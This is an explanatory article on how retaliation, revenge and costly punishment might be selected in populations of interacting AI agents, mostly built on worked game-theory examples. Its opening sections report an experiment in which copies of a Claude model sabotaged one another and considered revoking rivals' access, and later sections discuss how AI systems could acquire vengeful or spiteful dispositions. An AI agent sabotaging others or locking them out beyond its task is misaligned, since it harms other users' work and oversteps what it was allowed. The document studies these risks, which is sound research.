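# Retributive agents in populations of interacting AI systems: how punishment and revenge could be selected

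## What is a retributive agent, and what could select for one?

A retributive agent, or vengeful agent, values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm, apart from any later benefit. Biologists, economists and psychologists have long studied revenge and punishment in people and animals, because punishment can sustain cooperation in a group but can also destroy its gains. Companies have now begun to run many AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) in the same codebases and markets, where the agents can interfere with one another. Developers and users keep the agents that perform well and drop the rest. If retaliating improves an agent's results, this selection could make retaliation more common, and it could also favour agents that value retaliation for its own sake.

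Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model worked on the same Python program. Each copy was told to port it to a different language, and none knew of the others at the start. Suppose the copy assigned to Rust finds that a rival has overwritten its work with a TypeScript version, and it locks the rival's account. If it does this to teach the rival, or anyone watching, that overwriting will be punished, it is deterring. If it does this because it thinks the rival deserves it, and would do the same even if the rival had already finished and left, it is taking revenge. It may also lock the account only because the rival is preventing it from producing a working Rust program, in which case it would treat a faulty script the same way.

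In the runs, every model Anthropic tested soon took the interference for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the others. One agent, considering whether to revoke its rivals' access, wrote, "That would stop them from deploying." The agent was treating its rivals as an obstacle, but to an outside observer the lockout would have looked the same under any of the three motives.

### The vocabulary of hitting back

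Retaliation, the broadest term, means harming an agent, or withdrawing cooperation from it, because of what it did earlier, whatever the motive. The obstacle-remover does not quite retaliate, since it would also lock out a rival that had only announced its plans. Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another agent's. An agent chooses deterrent punishment for its expected effect on later behaviour. Counter-punishment occurs when a target punishes its punisher, and a feud is a repeated exchange of counter-punishment.

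Biologists draw some of these distinctions differently. In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) start from a classic definition in which one individual cheats another, the victim accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff, and the cheat then cooperates more, which makes up for the victim's loss. An older work they cite used the word "retribution" for much the same thing, although it is deterrence in the vocabulary above. Raihani and Bshary also prefer to exclude cases where the victim only withholds help, because it is easy to explain how an act evolves if it doesn't reduce the actor's own payoff.

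*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as an intrinsic motive to frustrate the preferences of others, at least under some conditions. It distinguishes a general wish to harm others, a wish to harm members of a particular group, and vengefulness, which a perceived wrong sets off. Evolutionary biologists instead define spite by its consequences, calling an act spiteful if it lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the recipient. Antisocial punishment is punishment of those who cooperate. Raihani and Bshary find it frequently in human experiments, so someone who is punished has not necessarily done anything to deserve it.

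### Telling the motives apart

An observer who sees only that one agent suffered harm and then harmed another can seldom tell why. Open punishment hurts the target and lets it know it was punished, so it serves both revenge and deterrence. Raihani and Bshary add a competitive motive, since people often punish to draw level with the target or get ahead of it. In laboratory games the punisher usually loses less than the target does, so punishing improves the punisher's relative position even if the target never changes its behavior.

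Deterrent and retributive motives predict different behaviour in a few situations, such as a known last round. A purely deterrent punisher has no reason to punish there if the players will not meet again and nobody else is watching. Yet people pay to punish in one-shot games and in games where the punishment arrives only after play has ended. This suggests a retributive motive, but the punisher may instead hope that a participant who learns of the punishment will behave better outside the laboratory.

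In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) tested whether people would punish someone who would never find out. In each of 54 one-shot games, a player could entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, who received two to six times that amount and returned none, a quarter or half of it. The player then had another 5 francs to spend on punishment, and each franc spent took two from the trustee. In the open condition, the trustee later received a message about the punishment. In the hidden condition, he received no message and could not infer the punishment from his earnings, because he did not know how much money he had originally received. The 111 men who played the punisher had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

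Players punished even when the punishment was hidden from the trustee. Trustees who returned nothing lost more to hidden punishment than fair trustees did, although open punishment was more frequent and heavier. A dislike of earning less than the trustee could also have produced this pattern, so the experimenters added games in which a computer chose the trustee's return. For returns of the same size, players spent significantly less on hidden punishment in these games, a difference that envy and general spite do not easily explain. The players' own accounts of their motives would have been misleading. They rated retribution at 1.75 on a five-point scale and deterrence at 3.06, and their ratings for retribution did not correlate with how much retributive punishing they had done.

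According to *Does suffering suffice?*, an experimental paper on the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, people may punish in secret from habit, because they still care about their reputation even when it is not at stake. The same explanation would apply to an AI agent that had learned to punish in training and never learned when to stop, so a single hidden test cannot fully settle whether harm is the agent's goal or a leftover habit.

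The severity of a punishment is another clue to whether an agent is retributive or punishes to deter. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of the psychology of revenge by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which found that people setting a punishment attend more to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent the next one. An agent that punishes to deter should care about the chance of repetition, and should punish no more than deterrence requires. That amount is easy to determine in a matrix game but hard to determine on a shared server.

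An agent that harms another to remove an obstacle does not care whether its target learns what happened, so secrecy alone will not distinguish it from an avenger. A useful test is to take away the target's power to interfere and see whether the agent keeps harming it.

### Two games and a rule of growth

Much of the theory of retaliation uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and receive the payoffs below. The row player's payoff is listed first.

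| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each of n players either contributes one unit or keeps it. A factor k multiplies the contributions, and all players share the result equally, so a player receives k/n for every contributor in the group, plus 1 if it kept its own unit. With four players and k = 2, each player gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. A lone free rider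 gets 2.5 and leaves the other three with 1.5 each. The game is meant to represent something like a rate-limited online service that many AI assistants share, where heavy use by each slows down all. Players see only how many others cooperated, not which ones. They also can't direct retaliation at free riders alone, since an agent that stops contributing hurts the contributors too. For this reason, experimenters often add a separate stage of costly punishment, in which a player can target specific individuals.

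Evolutionary game theory asks what happens when strategies spread according to their payoffs. Its basic tool is the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x (f − f̄),

where x is the share of the population using a strategy, f is that strategy's average payoff, and f̄ is the average over the whole population. A strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over that average. Take a large population in which half cooperate and half defect, and let agents meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma above. Cooperators score 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, defectors score 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, and the average is 2.25. The cooperators' share therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375. After a tenth of a unit of time it has dropped from 50% to about 46%, and the population's average payoff has dropped too, from 2.25 to about 2.17. It goes on falling towards 1 as the cooperators disappear.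 Nothing in the process looks after the common good.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare newcomer can spread once nearly everyone uses it. This holds if the strategy does better against itself than the newcomer does against it. If those two payoffs tie, the strategy must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Defection is evolutionarily stable because, among defectors, a defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets 0.

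Now suppose that the cooperators punish, each giving up 1 point to deduct 3 from any defector it meets. A punisher gets 3 with another punisher and −1 with a defector, while a defector gets 2 with a punisher and 1 with another defector. Defection is still stable, because 1 beats −1. But punishing is now stable against defection too, because 3 beats 2, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. If x is the punishers' share, punishers score 4x − 1 on average and defectors score 1 + x, and the two are equal at x = 2/3. Punishers die out below that share and take over above it. This makes two thirds the invasion threshold in this example, the share a strategy must exceed to do better than its rivals. However, cooperators that never punish do better than punishers while any defectors remain and equally well afterwards, so punishers have no stable defence against these second-order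 free riders.

The motive for punishing does not enter this calculation. An avenger and a calculating deterrer that punish on the same occasions get the same score, so selection favours neither. It can favour one over the other only if they behave differently, or if other agents can tell them apart and treat them differently. Macé and colleagues give the example of a "grim trigger" agent, which cooperates until somebody defects and then punishes without end. If the threat keeps everyone cooperating, the agent never has to carry out the punishment, so its excessive harshness does not lower its score and selection would not act on it.

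### What does the selecting

Selection, in the broad sense that matters for AI, is any process that makes some behaviours or dispositions more common because of how they score. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants propagate at different rates. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) concludes that evolutionary forces will influence which AIs people copy and which fade away, even with humans overseeing development.

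According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the most important selection pressure on today's leading AI systems is gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to improve its score on a training objective. The paper compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and compares evolution to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make to use, copy or ban particular models. It also distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist without adaptation. For example, an agent that loses every contest is under competitive pressure, but it is not under selection pressure if it never changes and nobody replaces it.

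Hammond and colleagues list vengefulness among the dispositions that evolution plausibly favoured in humans, and they describe two ways AI systems could acquire it. Training may pit agents against each other, for instance through relative scoring, which rewards or retains an agent for doing better than others, so that one agent's loss is another's gain. Or a model may pick up vengefulness from human text and feedback. Macé and colleagues list four routes to spite in training. Hammond and colleagues accept that cooperation often needs somebody willing to punish defectors, but they consider vengefulness a crude way to do this. All this is conjecture for now, and they say it is a largely unanswered question whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict.

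Users' choices are easier to model. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users, each with an AI assistant built on one of three language models and told to be either selfish or collectively minded. Each user compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer. The further ahead the peer is, the more likely the user is to copy the peer's model and instruction. The intensity of selection is how strongly this gap affects the choice, and Hammond and colleagues regard it as crucial for predicting outcomes. In larger groups, the simulated population settled on mostly selfish assistants, and welfare was low for everyone. These users respond only to payoffs, whereas real customers also have habits, contracts and budgets, so the result indicates the direction of selection pressure but is not a forecast.

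Prompts can also evolve while the underlying model stays fixed. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents solve arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded copies of successful agents' prompts. Where the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where it charged for each token (roughly, each word fragment) that an agent produced, output halved and accuracy fell to 10%, though nothing in that market penalised accuracy. A control without selection showed no significant change over its ten runs. The agents knew nothing of the payment rules and had no memory, so they cannot have been scheming. Similarly, a readiness to retaliate could spread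 because it accompanies a trait that customers pay for, such as persistence. However, Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits that they already knew to be linked, and nobody has shown that persistence and retaliation are.

Agents also influence one another directly, and what they copy may have little to do with payoff. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) contrasts simple rule-based agents, which copy whichever strategy earns more, with language-model agents that propose norms in words, learn from observed outcomes and vote on a rule for the group. What spreads among the language-model agents depends partly on the model's own leanings and the wording of its prompts. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that spread because agents pass them on through messages and memory files, whether or not the ideas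 help the agents do their work. In its experiments, harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. A grudge might spread in the same way, but it would face the same obstacles.

### Where the biological comparison fails

A gradient update changes one network in the direction set by its designers' objective, while natural selection depends on variants arising and competing. AI systems can also change much faster and further than organisms. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can rewrite and recombine software components almost freely, and that agents can send each other vast amounts of information. A bad disposition could therefore spread quickly, but developers could also remove it quickly, and the same speed makes theories about selection easier to test. How far AI populations will evolve in an uncontrolled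 way is still disputed; Pilgrim and colleagues cite papers by Boudry, Friederich and Müller, among others.

The unit of selection is a further difficulty. An animal that drives off a rival may leave more offspring than the rival does. But the three Claude copies in the opening case all ran on the same network, and Anthropic still had that one network whichever copy won. One copy's victory over another cannot by itself make the model's dispositions more common. It would also have to earn reward in training or win the model customers from its competitors. If it did neither, other agents could still copy the winner's prompt or notes, but this would spread the prompt or notes rather than the model's dispositions.

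## When does a strategy of hitting back spread between pairs?

The mildest way to retaliate is to stop cooperating with a partner that has stopped cooperating. This need not reduce the retaliator's immediate payoff, unlike the costly punishment that players use in groups. Whether the retaliator benefits depends on what the partner does next, so theorists study pairs that meet repeatedly.

The usual model is the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each round, a cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with a larger benefit b, while a defector gives up nothing and provides nothing. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists the payoffs as b − c for each player if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −c and the defector gets b. The examples below use b = 3 and c = 1, so the four payoffs are 2, 0, −1 and 3. After each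 round, another follows with probability w = 0.9, so a match lasts 1/(1 − w) = 10 rounds on average.

### How a threat keeps two players cooperating

Two grim trigger players, which cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, earn 2 in every round, or 20 over an average match. Suppose one of them defects in the first round. It gets 3, but its partner will never cooperate again, so the best it can do afterwards is 0 per round. Cooperating is at least as good as long as

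(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

In this example, w must be at least one third. The condition is the same in later rounds because the expected number of remaining rounds never changes.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the same threshold for reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. They replace w with the discount factor γ, the weight a learner gives to a reward one round later. Developers set γ, and a learner with γ below one third would have no reason to heed the threat in this game, however often it met the same partner.

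Tit-for-tat is a milder threat. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, and tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. It won again in a larger tournament with 62 entries, as he recounts on the University of Michigan's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists the four properties to which Axelrod attributed success in these tournaments: a good strategy never defects first, retaliates, resumes cooperation once the opponent does, and is easy for opponents to understand.

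### Getting started among defectors

The threat of retaliation can keep cooperation going, but it does not explain how retaliators become common in a population of agents that always defect. The table shows what the row player earns over an average match.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 |
| Constant defector | 3 | 0 |

If x is tit-for-tat's share of the population and players meet at random, a tit-for-tat player averages 20x − (1 − x) = 21x − 1 and a defector averages 3x. The two are equal at x = 1/18, or about 5.6%. In general, the invasion threshold is

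x = c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

This threshold is far below the two thirds that costly punishers needed in the earlier one-shot example. A defector can cheat a tit-for-tat player only once, but two tit-for-tat players benefit from each other for the whole match. The threshold falls from 50% at w = 0.5 to about 0.5% at w = 0.99.

A single newcomer in a large population is still below the threshold, because it loses 1 to every defector it meets and almost never meets its own kind. Axelrod proposed that reciprocators could start in a small cluster, an idea he developed further with the biologist William Hamilton. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players have a fraction r of their matches with one another and the rest with defectors. They average 20r − (1 − r), while the defectors, who nearly always meet other defectors, average close to 0. The cluster grows if r is more than 1/21, or about one match in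 twenty, however small its share of the population. A company that assigned several copies of the same agent to one project could create such a cluster without intending to.

Agents that seldom meet the same partner twice can still retaliate if they know how a partner has treated others. Geng and colleagues model agents that refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation. This strategy is stable if γq > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing the partner's reputation. With γ = 0.9 and the payoffs used here, q must exceed 37%. The simplest scoring rule counts every defection as bad, so an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation. Rules that treat such a refusal as justified avoid this, but observers must also know the reputation of the agent that was refused.

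### What one mistake does

The calculations so far assume that no agent makes a mistake, but software agents do. For instance, an agent's reply may fail to arrive, and its partner may take the silence for a refusal. The table shows the moves of two tit-for-tat players, A and B, after A defects by accident (C stands for cooperate and D for defect).

| Round | A | B | Payoffs | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
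| 1 | C | C | 2, 2 | Both cooperate |
| 2 | D | C | 3, −1 | A defects by mistake |
| 3 | C | D | −1, 3 | A copies B's cooperation; B copies A's defection |
| 4 | D | C | 3, −1 | A copies B's defection; B copies A's cooperation |
| 5 | C | D | −1, 3 | As in round 3 |

The two players keep retaliating for each other's last defection, although neither meant to start a feud. While this continues, each averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1 per round instead of 2.

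The alternation continues until one player makes another mistake. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both then defect in every round until a further mistake starts the alternation again. When mistakes are rare and equally likely on every move, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The long-run average payoff is therefore ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1, half the payoff from full cooperation.

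Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average, because a pair that makes fewer mistakes also stays stuck for longer after each one. It does help in short matches, since with a 1% chance of error on each move, about 82% of ten-round matches contain no mistakes. Grim trigger does worse than tit-for-tat in long matches because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Geng and colleagues also find that it is fragile when learners occasionally try random moves.

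*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similar weakness across whole populations. If players respond only to their partner's last move, and always in the same way, any error rate above zero removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation. Players that also consider their own last move keep this advantage only when errors are infrequent.

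### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, but it also cooperates after some of the partner's defections, with probability g. Forgiveness repairs mistakes, but too much of it invites exploitation. By defecting once, the partner of a generous player saves c. In exchange, the generous player's chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 1 to g, and this costs the partner wb(1 − g) on average. Defection therefore does not pay as long as

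c ≤ wb(1 − g), or g ≤ 1 − c/(wb).

In a very long relationship, w is close to 1, so the limit is about 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here. At w = 0.9 it is 63%. Below the limit, players that forgive more lose less to mistakes when they meet one another, so selection raises g. If both players forgive two thirds of defections, an accident leads to an average of 0.5 retaliations (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ...), whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating until the next accident. In the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that generous tit-for-tat can take over a population once tit-for-tat has driven out the defectors.

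By the same arithmetic, retaliation can lower a player's own score. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner has just defected. Hitting back saves 1 now, but it provokes a defection in the next round that loses the player 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A player that only wants a high score should therefore always cooperate with this partner, even after a defection. Geng and colleagues likewise find that tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium for reinforcement learners. When γ is above c/b, each learner does better by switching to unconditional cooperation, and when γ is below c/b, by always defecting.

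Evolving populations can lose their retaliators in the same way. As long as nobody defects on purpose, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players, and slightly more when there are mistakes, because they don't answer an accidental defection with another. As they spread, the population goes on cooperating, but fewer of its members would retaliate against a defector. A constant defector earns 3 from a match with a tit-for-tat player and 30 from a match with an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 63% of a population whose other members play tit-for-tat, a defector earns more than the 20 that everyone else gets, and defection returns. If the others are generous players who already forgive as much as they safely can, even a small share of unconditional cooperators lets defection return.

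Win-stay, lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1993, prevents this. A player using it repeats its last move after a good payoff (2 or 3) and changes its move after a bad one (0 or −1). If one of two such players defects by accident, it gets 3 and defects again, while its partner gets −1 and switches to defection. Both then get 0 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake. If a win-stay player accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 3 and keeps defecting, because the cooperator never retaliates. Unconditional cooperators therefore do badly against win-stay players and cannot spread.

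A player that defects once on a win-stay, lose-shift partner gains b, gives up two rounds of b − c, and then returns to cooperation. The strategy deters this only if b < (b − c)(1 + w), or w > c/(b − c), so w must exceed one half here instead of one third. Win-stay, lose-shift also has trouble getting started. Against a constant defector it cooperates every other round and loses 1 each time, so its invasion threshold in this example is 56%, ten times that of tit-for-tat. This explains why, in theory, strict retaliators tend to make the first inroads among defectors and other strategies replace them later.

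Simulated learners do not all follow this order. In one set of simulations by Geng and colleagues, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, agents that began by always defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift directly. Random variation in the small batches of experience they learned from helped them escape defection. In another set, agents learned to choose among ready-made strategies that responded only to the partner's last move. They went from constant defection to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat. They then cycled endlessly among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a perverse strategy that defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. Cooperation still stayed close to 100%, so a population can keep cooperating after it loses its retaliators.

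This instability is general, and *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* takes its title from it. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about where populations end up, but its model assumes that matches never end and that players value distant rounds as much as the present one.

### Retaliation as a means of extortion

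Tit-for-tat never earns more than its opponent in a match, but it won Axelrod's tournaments because it and its opponents both tended to score well. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* divides most well-known strategies into partners, which aim at mutual cooperation, and rivals, which make sure the opponent does not earn more than they do. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how much control a rival could have over payoffs. With the zero-determinant strategies they discovered, a player can fix a linear relation between its own long-run payoff and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

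The extortionate kind ensures that the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is χ times the opponent's gain, with χ greater than 1. In the donation game, one way to obtain χ = 3 is to cooperate with probability 0.6 after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. If the opponent cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction 0.6y. Over a long match, the extortioner averages 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y per round, and the opponent averages 1.8y − y = 0.8y. The opponent can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets 0.8 per round and the extortioner gets 2.4, whereas mutual cooperation would give them 2 each. The extortioner retaliates against every defection, as tit-for-tat does, but it also defects after 40% of the opponent's cooperative moves.

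Giving in is the best reply to an extortioner that will never change. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead consider an extortioner that adapts. They look for "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner always earns less the more it demands. Generous tit-for-tat is one, as long as it forgives less than the maximum. Against a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives a third of defections, an extortioner with χ = 3 gets 1.33 per round. It gets 1.45 if it lowers its demand to χ = 2, and its payoff rises to 2 as χ approaches 1, which is tit-for-tat. An extortioner that adjusts its demand to maximise its own payoff will therefore end up offering an equal split.

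Against an extortioner with χ = 3, a player that refuses to give in gets 0.44 per round while it holds out, compared with 0.8 if it gave in. If the extortioner eventually becomes fair, the player then gets 1.2 more per round than it would have by giving in, so it needs about thirty fair rounds to make up for a hundred rounds of resistance. If the extortioner cannot learn, or the match ends too soon, the player never makes up the loss.

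Not every retaliating strategy has this effect. Chen and Fu show that win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only if players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than players who always defect, which never happens in a donation game. In the example here, an extortioner facing win-stay, lose-shift earns more by demanding more, with 0.84 at χ = 2 and 0.92 at χ = 3. A player that forgives two thirds of defections doesn't teach fairness either, because its opponent averages 2 whatever the opponent demands. Chen and Fu also find that some unbending strategies work only on learners that start out fairly cooperative and leave the others defecting for good. Generous strategies below the limit, however, bring every learner in their model to full cooperation.

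Selection over a whole population usually works against extortioners, because two of them get nothing from each other. In Chen and Fu's simulations with 100 players, extortion almost disappeared when selection was strong. In a population of two, extortion spreads instead, because a strategy can spread only by outscoring the one other player, and an extortioner always outscores the unbending strategy they tested. Choosing between two agents by which one won their match rewards only relative score, so it would favour extortion even where extortion lowers both scores.

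### People who would not be disciplined

Experiments with people support part of this theory. Chen and Fu cite studies in which fixed computer programs extorted human players. The programs earned more than the humans, but the humans cooperated much less, which reduced the programs' gains. When people knew they were playing a preprogrammed machine, some stopped resisting, which is reasonable because refusing to cooperate does not change a fixed program's strategy.

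Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 biology students in Kiel with each other for 49 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 30 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other player nothing. Every player could also receive €5 if the pair earned more than 30 cents per round. Fifteen pairs had no other bonus. In 18 pairs, one player could win a further €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and both players knew which of them it was. In another 18, either player could win the €10.

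Without the €10 bonus, players cooperated in 55% of their decisions, and several behaved like generous zero-determinant players. With it, cooperation fell to 35%, and mutual defection rose from 24% of rounds to about 45%. Partners of the players whom Becks and Milinski classed as extortioners often defected, at a cost to themselves. But the extortioners did not become fairer in response. They returned cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30 when only one player could win the bonus, and showed no improvement when both could. Excluding the €10, they earned less than the generous players did in the games without the bonus. Extortion paid only because of the €10, which was more than the roughly €9 that an average player in the games with this bonus earned from all 49 rounds.

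These players do not contradict the theory, which assumes an extortioner that wants the highest payoff from the game itself. They had good reason to accept a poor score as long as their partner's was worse. The evidence that they resisted discipline is also weaker than it looks, because Becks and Milinski counted players as extortioners only if they finished at least 10% ahead. Players whose partners had forced them to play fairly would probably have fallen below that threshold and been left out of the comparison.

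## How does costly punishment take hold in a group, and what undermines it?

In a group of more than two, a player who withholds cooperation to punish a free rider also hurts everyone else, so most models of groups let players give up some of their own payoff to fine particular members. The punisher loses payoff by fining, while everyone gains if the fine works, so agents that fine others do not automatically outscore agents that don't.

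### How many punishers it takes

Take a worked example in which random groups of five, from a large population, play a public goods game once. Each contribution costs 1 and the multiplier is 3, so every member gets 0.6 back per contribution, and a contributor loses 0.4 on its own. Punishers contribute, and then pay 1 for each defector in their group to deduct 3 from it. Defectors do neither. If x is the punishers' share of the population, a player's four groupmates include 4x punishers and 4(1 − x) defectors on average. The average payoffs are

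punisher: 0.6(1 + 4x) − 1 − 4(1 − x) = 6.4x − 4.4

defector: 0.6 × 4x − 3 × 4x = −9.6x

The two are equal at x = 4.4/16, so the invasion threshold is 27.5%. Above it the punishers take over and everyone ends up with 2 per game. Below it the defectors take over and everyone gets 0. For a group of size n, a multiplier r, a contribution c, a cost k per defector punished and a fine f per punisher, the threshold is

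x = [c(1 − r/n) + (n − 1)k] / [(n − 1)(k + f)].

This is well below the two thirds in the earlier two-player example, because a defector here saves only 0.4 by not contributing and risks up to four fines.

The main obstacle is the cost of punishing. A lone punisher among four defectors loses 4.4, including 4 spent on fining them. Raising the fine from 3 to 9 lowers the threshold to 11%. With the fine kept at 3, enlarging the group hardly changes the threshold but greatly increases the first punishers' losses. In a group of 21, the threshold is 26% and a lone punisher loses almost 21.

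### Cooperators who leave the punishing to others

The population may also include second-order free riders, which contribute but never punish. If d is the defectors' share of the population, these free riders score 4d more per game than punishers, or 0.2 more when 5% of players defect. Punishing defectors is itself a public good, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, so the free riders exploit punishers much as defectors exploit contributors. When nobody defects, the shares of punishers and free riders drift at random.

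In a population of contributors, a defector saves 0.4 and can expect to lose 12p in fines, where p is the punishers' share. Defection therefore pays only when p is below about 3.3%. Maintaining cooperation takes far fewer punishers than establishing it among defectors, but nothing keeps their share above this threshold. Once it drifts lower and defectors return, punishers must again pay to fine them while second-order free riders pay nothing, so the punishers decline just when the group needs more of them.

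*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) starts from two separate problems with costly punishment: rare punishers cannot overturn a society of free riders, and once punishers are established, cooperators who don't punish displace them. Some proposed solutions address only one of these problems.

### Making punishment pay for itself

In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled groups that stay together for many rounds. Their population included reluctant cooperators, which defect until someone punishes them and contribute afterwards. With the payoffs of the worked example, a lone punisher among four reluctant cooperators loses 4.4 in the first round and earns 2 in every later one, so it has a net gain by the fourth round. A group without a punisher earns nothing. Punishment can therefore spread even when punishers are rare, if groups last long enough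 and defectors start contributing once punished.

The other members of the group also earn 2 in each later round, and a cooperator that never punishes earns this without paying for any fines. According to Henrich and Boyd's summary of the 1992 result, punishment that benefits the punisher may increase at first but "cannot exceed a modest frequency".

Boyd and Richerson's remedy was a stricter rule, under which players punish both defectors and anyone who fails to punish. If nearly everyone follows this rule, a player that doesn't punish saves a little but is fined by the whole group. The same reasoning applies to any rule, as the title of their paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, indicates. Suppose the rule in the worked example is that each member must destroy 1 unit for nobody's benefit. A lone dissenter saves 1 unit but loses 12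 in fines from its four groupmates, so dissent cannot spread. This comparison doesn't depend on the multiplier r, which measures how much good a contribution does. In the same way, a team of software agents could keep its bugs unreported by fining any member that reported one.

People may be more selective than this. The experiment in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) compared the two motives and found that people punished defection but not nonconformity. If that holds generally, human punishers would enforce a wasteful custom less readily than the model's punishers do.

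Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues also added punishment of non-punishers to their model in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007) and found that it made surprisingly little difference. A player's failure to punish shows only when there is a defector to punish, and in their simulations defectors, cooperators and punishers were rarely present together.

### Opting out

Hauert and colleagues' main proposal addresses the first problem, how punishers get started, by letting players stay out of the public goods game and collect a small fixed income. In their simulations, the population has 100 members, groups have up to five players, contributions are multiplied by 3, a fine of 1 costs the punisher 0.3, and staying out earns 1. Members tend to copy others who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random.

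When most players defect, players do better by staying out, because a game among defectors earns nothing. As more players leave, the groups that still form become small. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 1.5 times what they put in, and a punisher has at most one defector to fine. Punishers can then spread from a few individuals. Without punishers, the population cycles: cooperation spreads, groups grow, defection becomes profitable again, and players leave. With punishers, the cycle usually stops for a long time once the population is cooperative. The table gives the share of time each type dominates the population when random experiments are rare.

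| Version of the game | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Optional, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Optional, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Optional, punishers also fine non-participants | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

In the last version, more coercion produces less cooperation. Fining non-participants helps punishers once they are established, but it hinders them when they are rare and almost everyone has stayed out.

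Second-order free riders still undermine the punishers' dominance from time to time through random drift, so the option to leave repairs the damage but doesn't prevent it. Leaving also requires a safe alternative, and Hauert and colleagues give the climate as a case where nobody can leave the game. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* finds that the option to leave has a stronger effect when an institution levies the fines, with even modest fines letting the cooperative norm take over permanently, but that it does little for systems that reward contributors.

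Sasaki and Uchida reverse the idea by letting cooperators expel free riders, who then get no share of the return. If four of five players contribute in the worked example, each member receives 2.4. Expelling the free rider raises this to 3, so a cooperator gains if it gives up less than 0.6 to do so. In their model, expulsion overcomes both problems even when it is costly and sometimes fails.

### Pooling the cost

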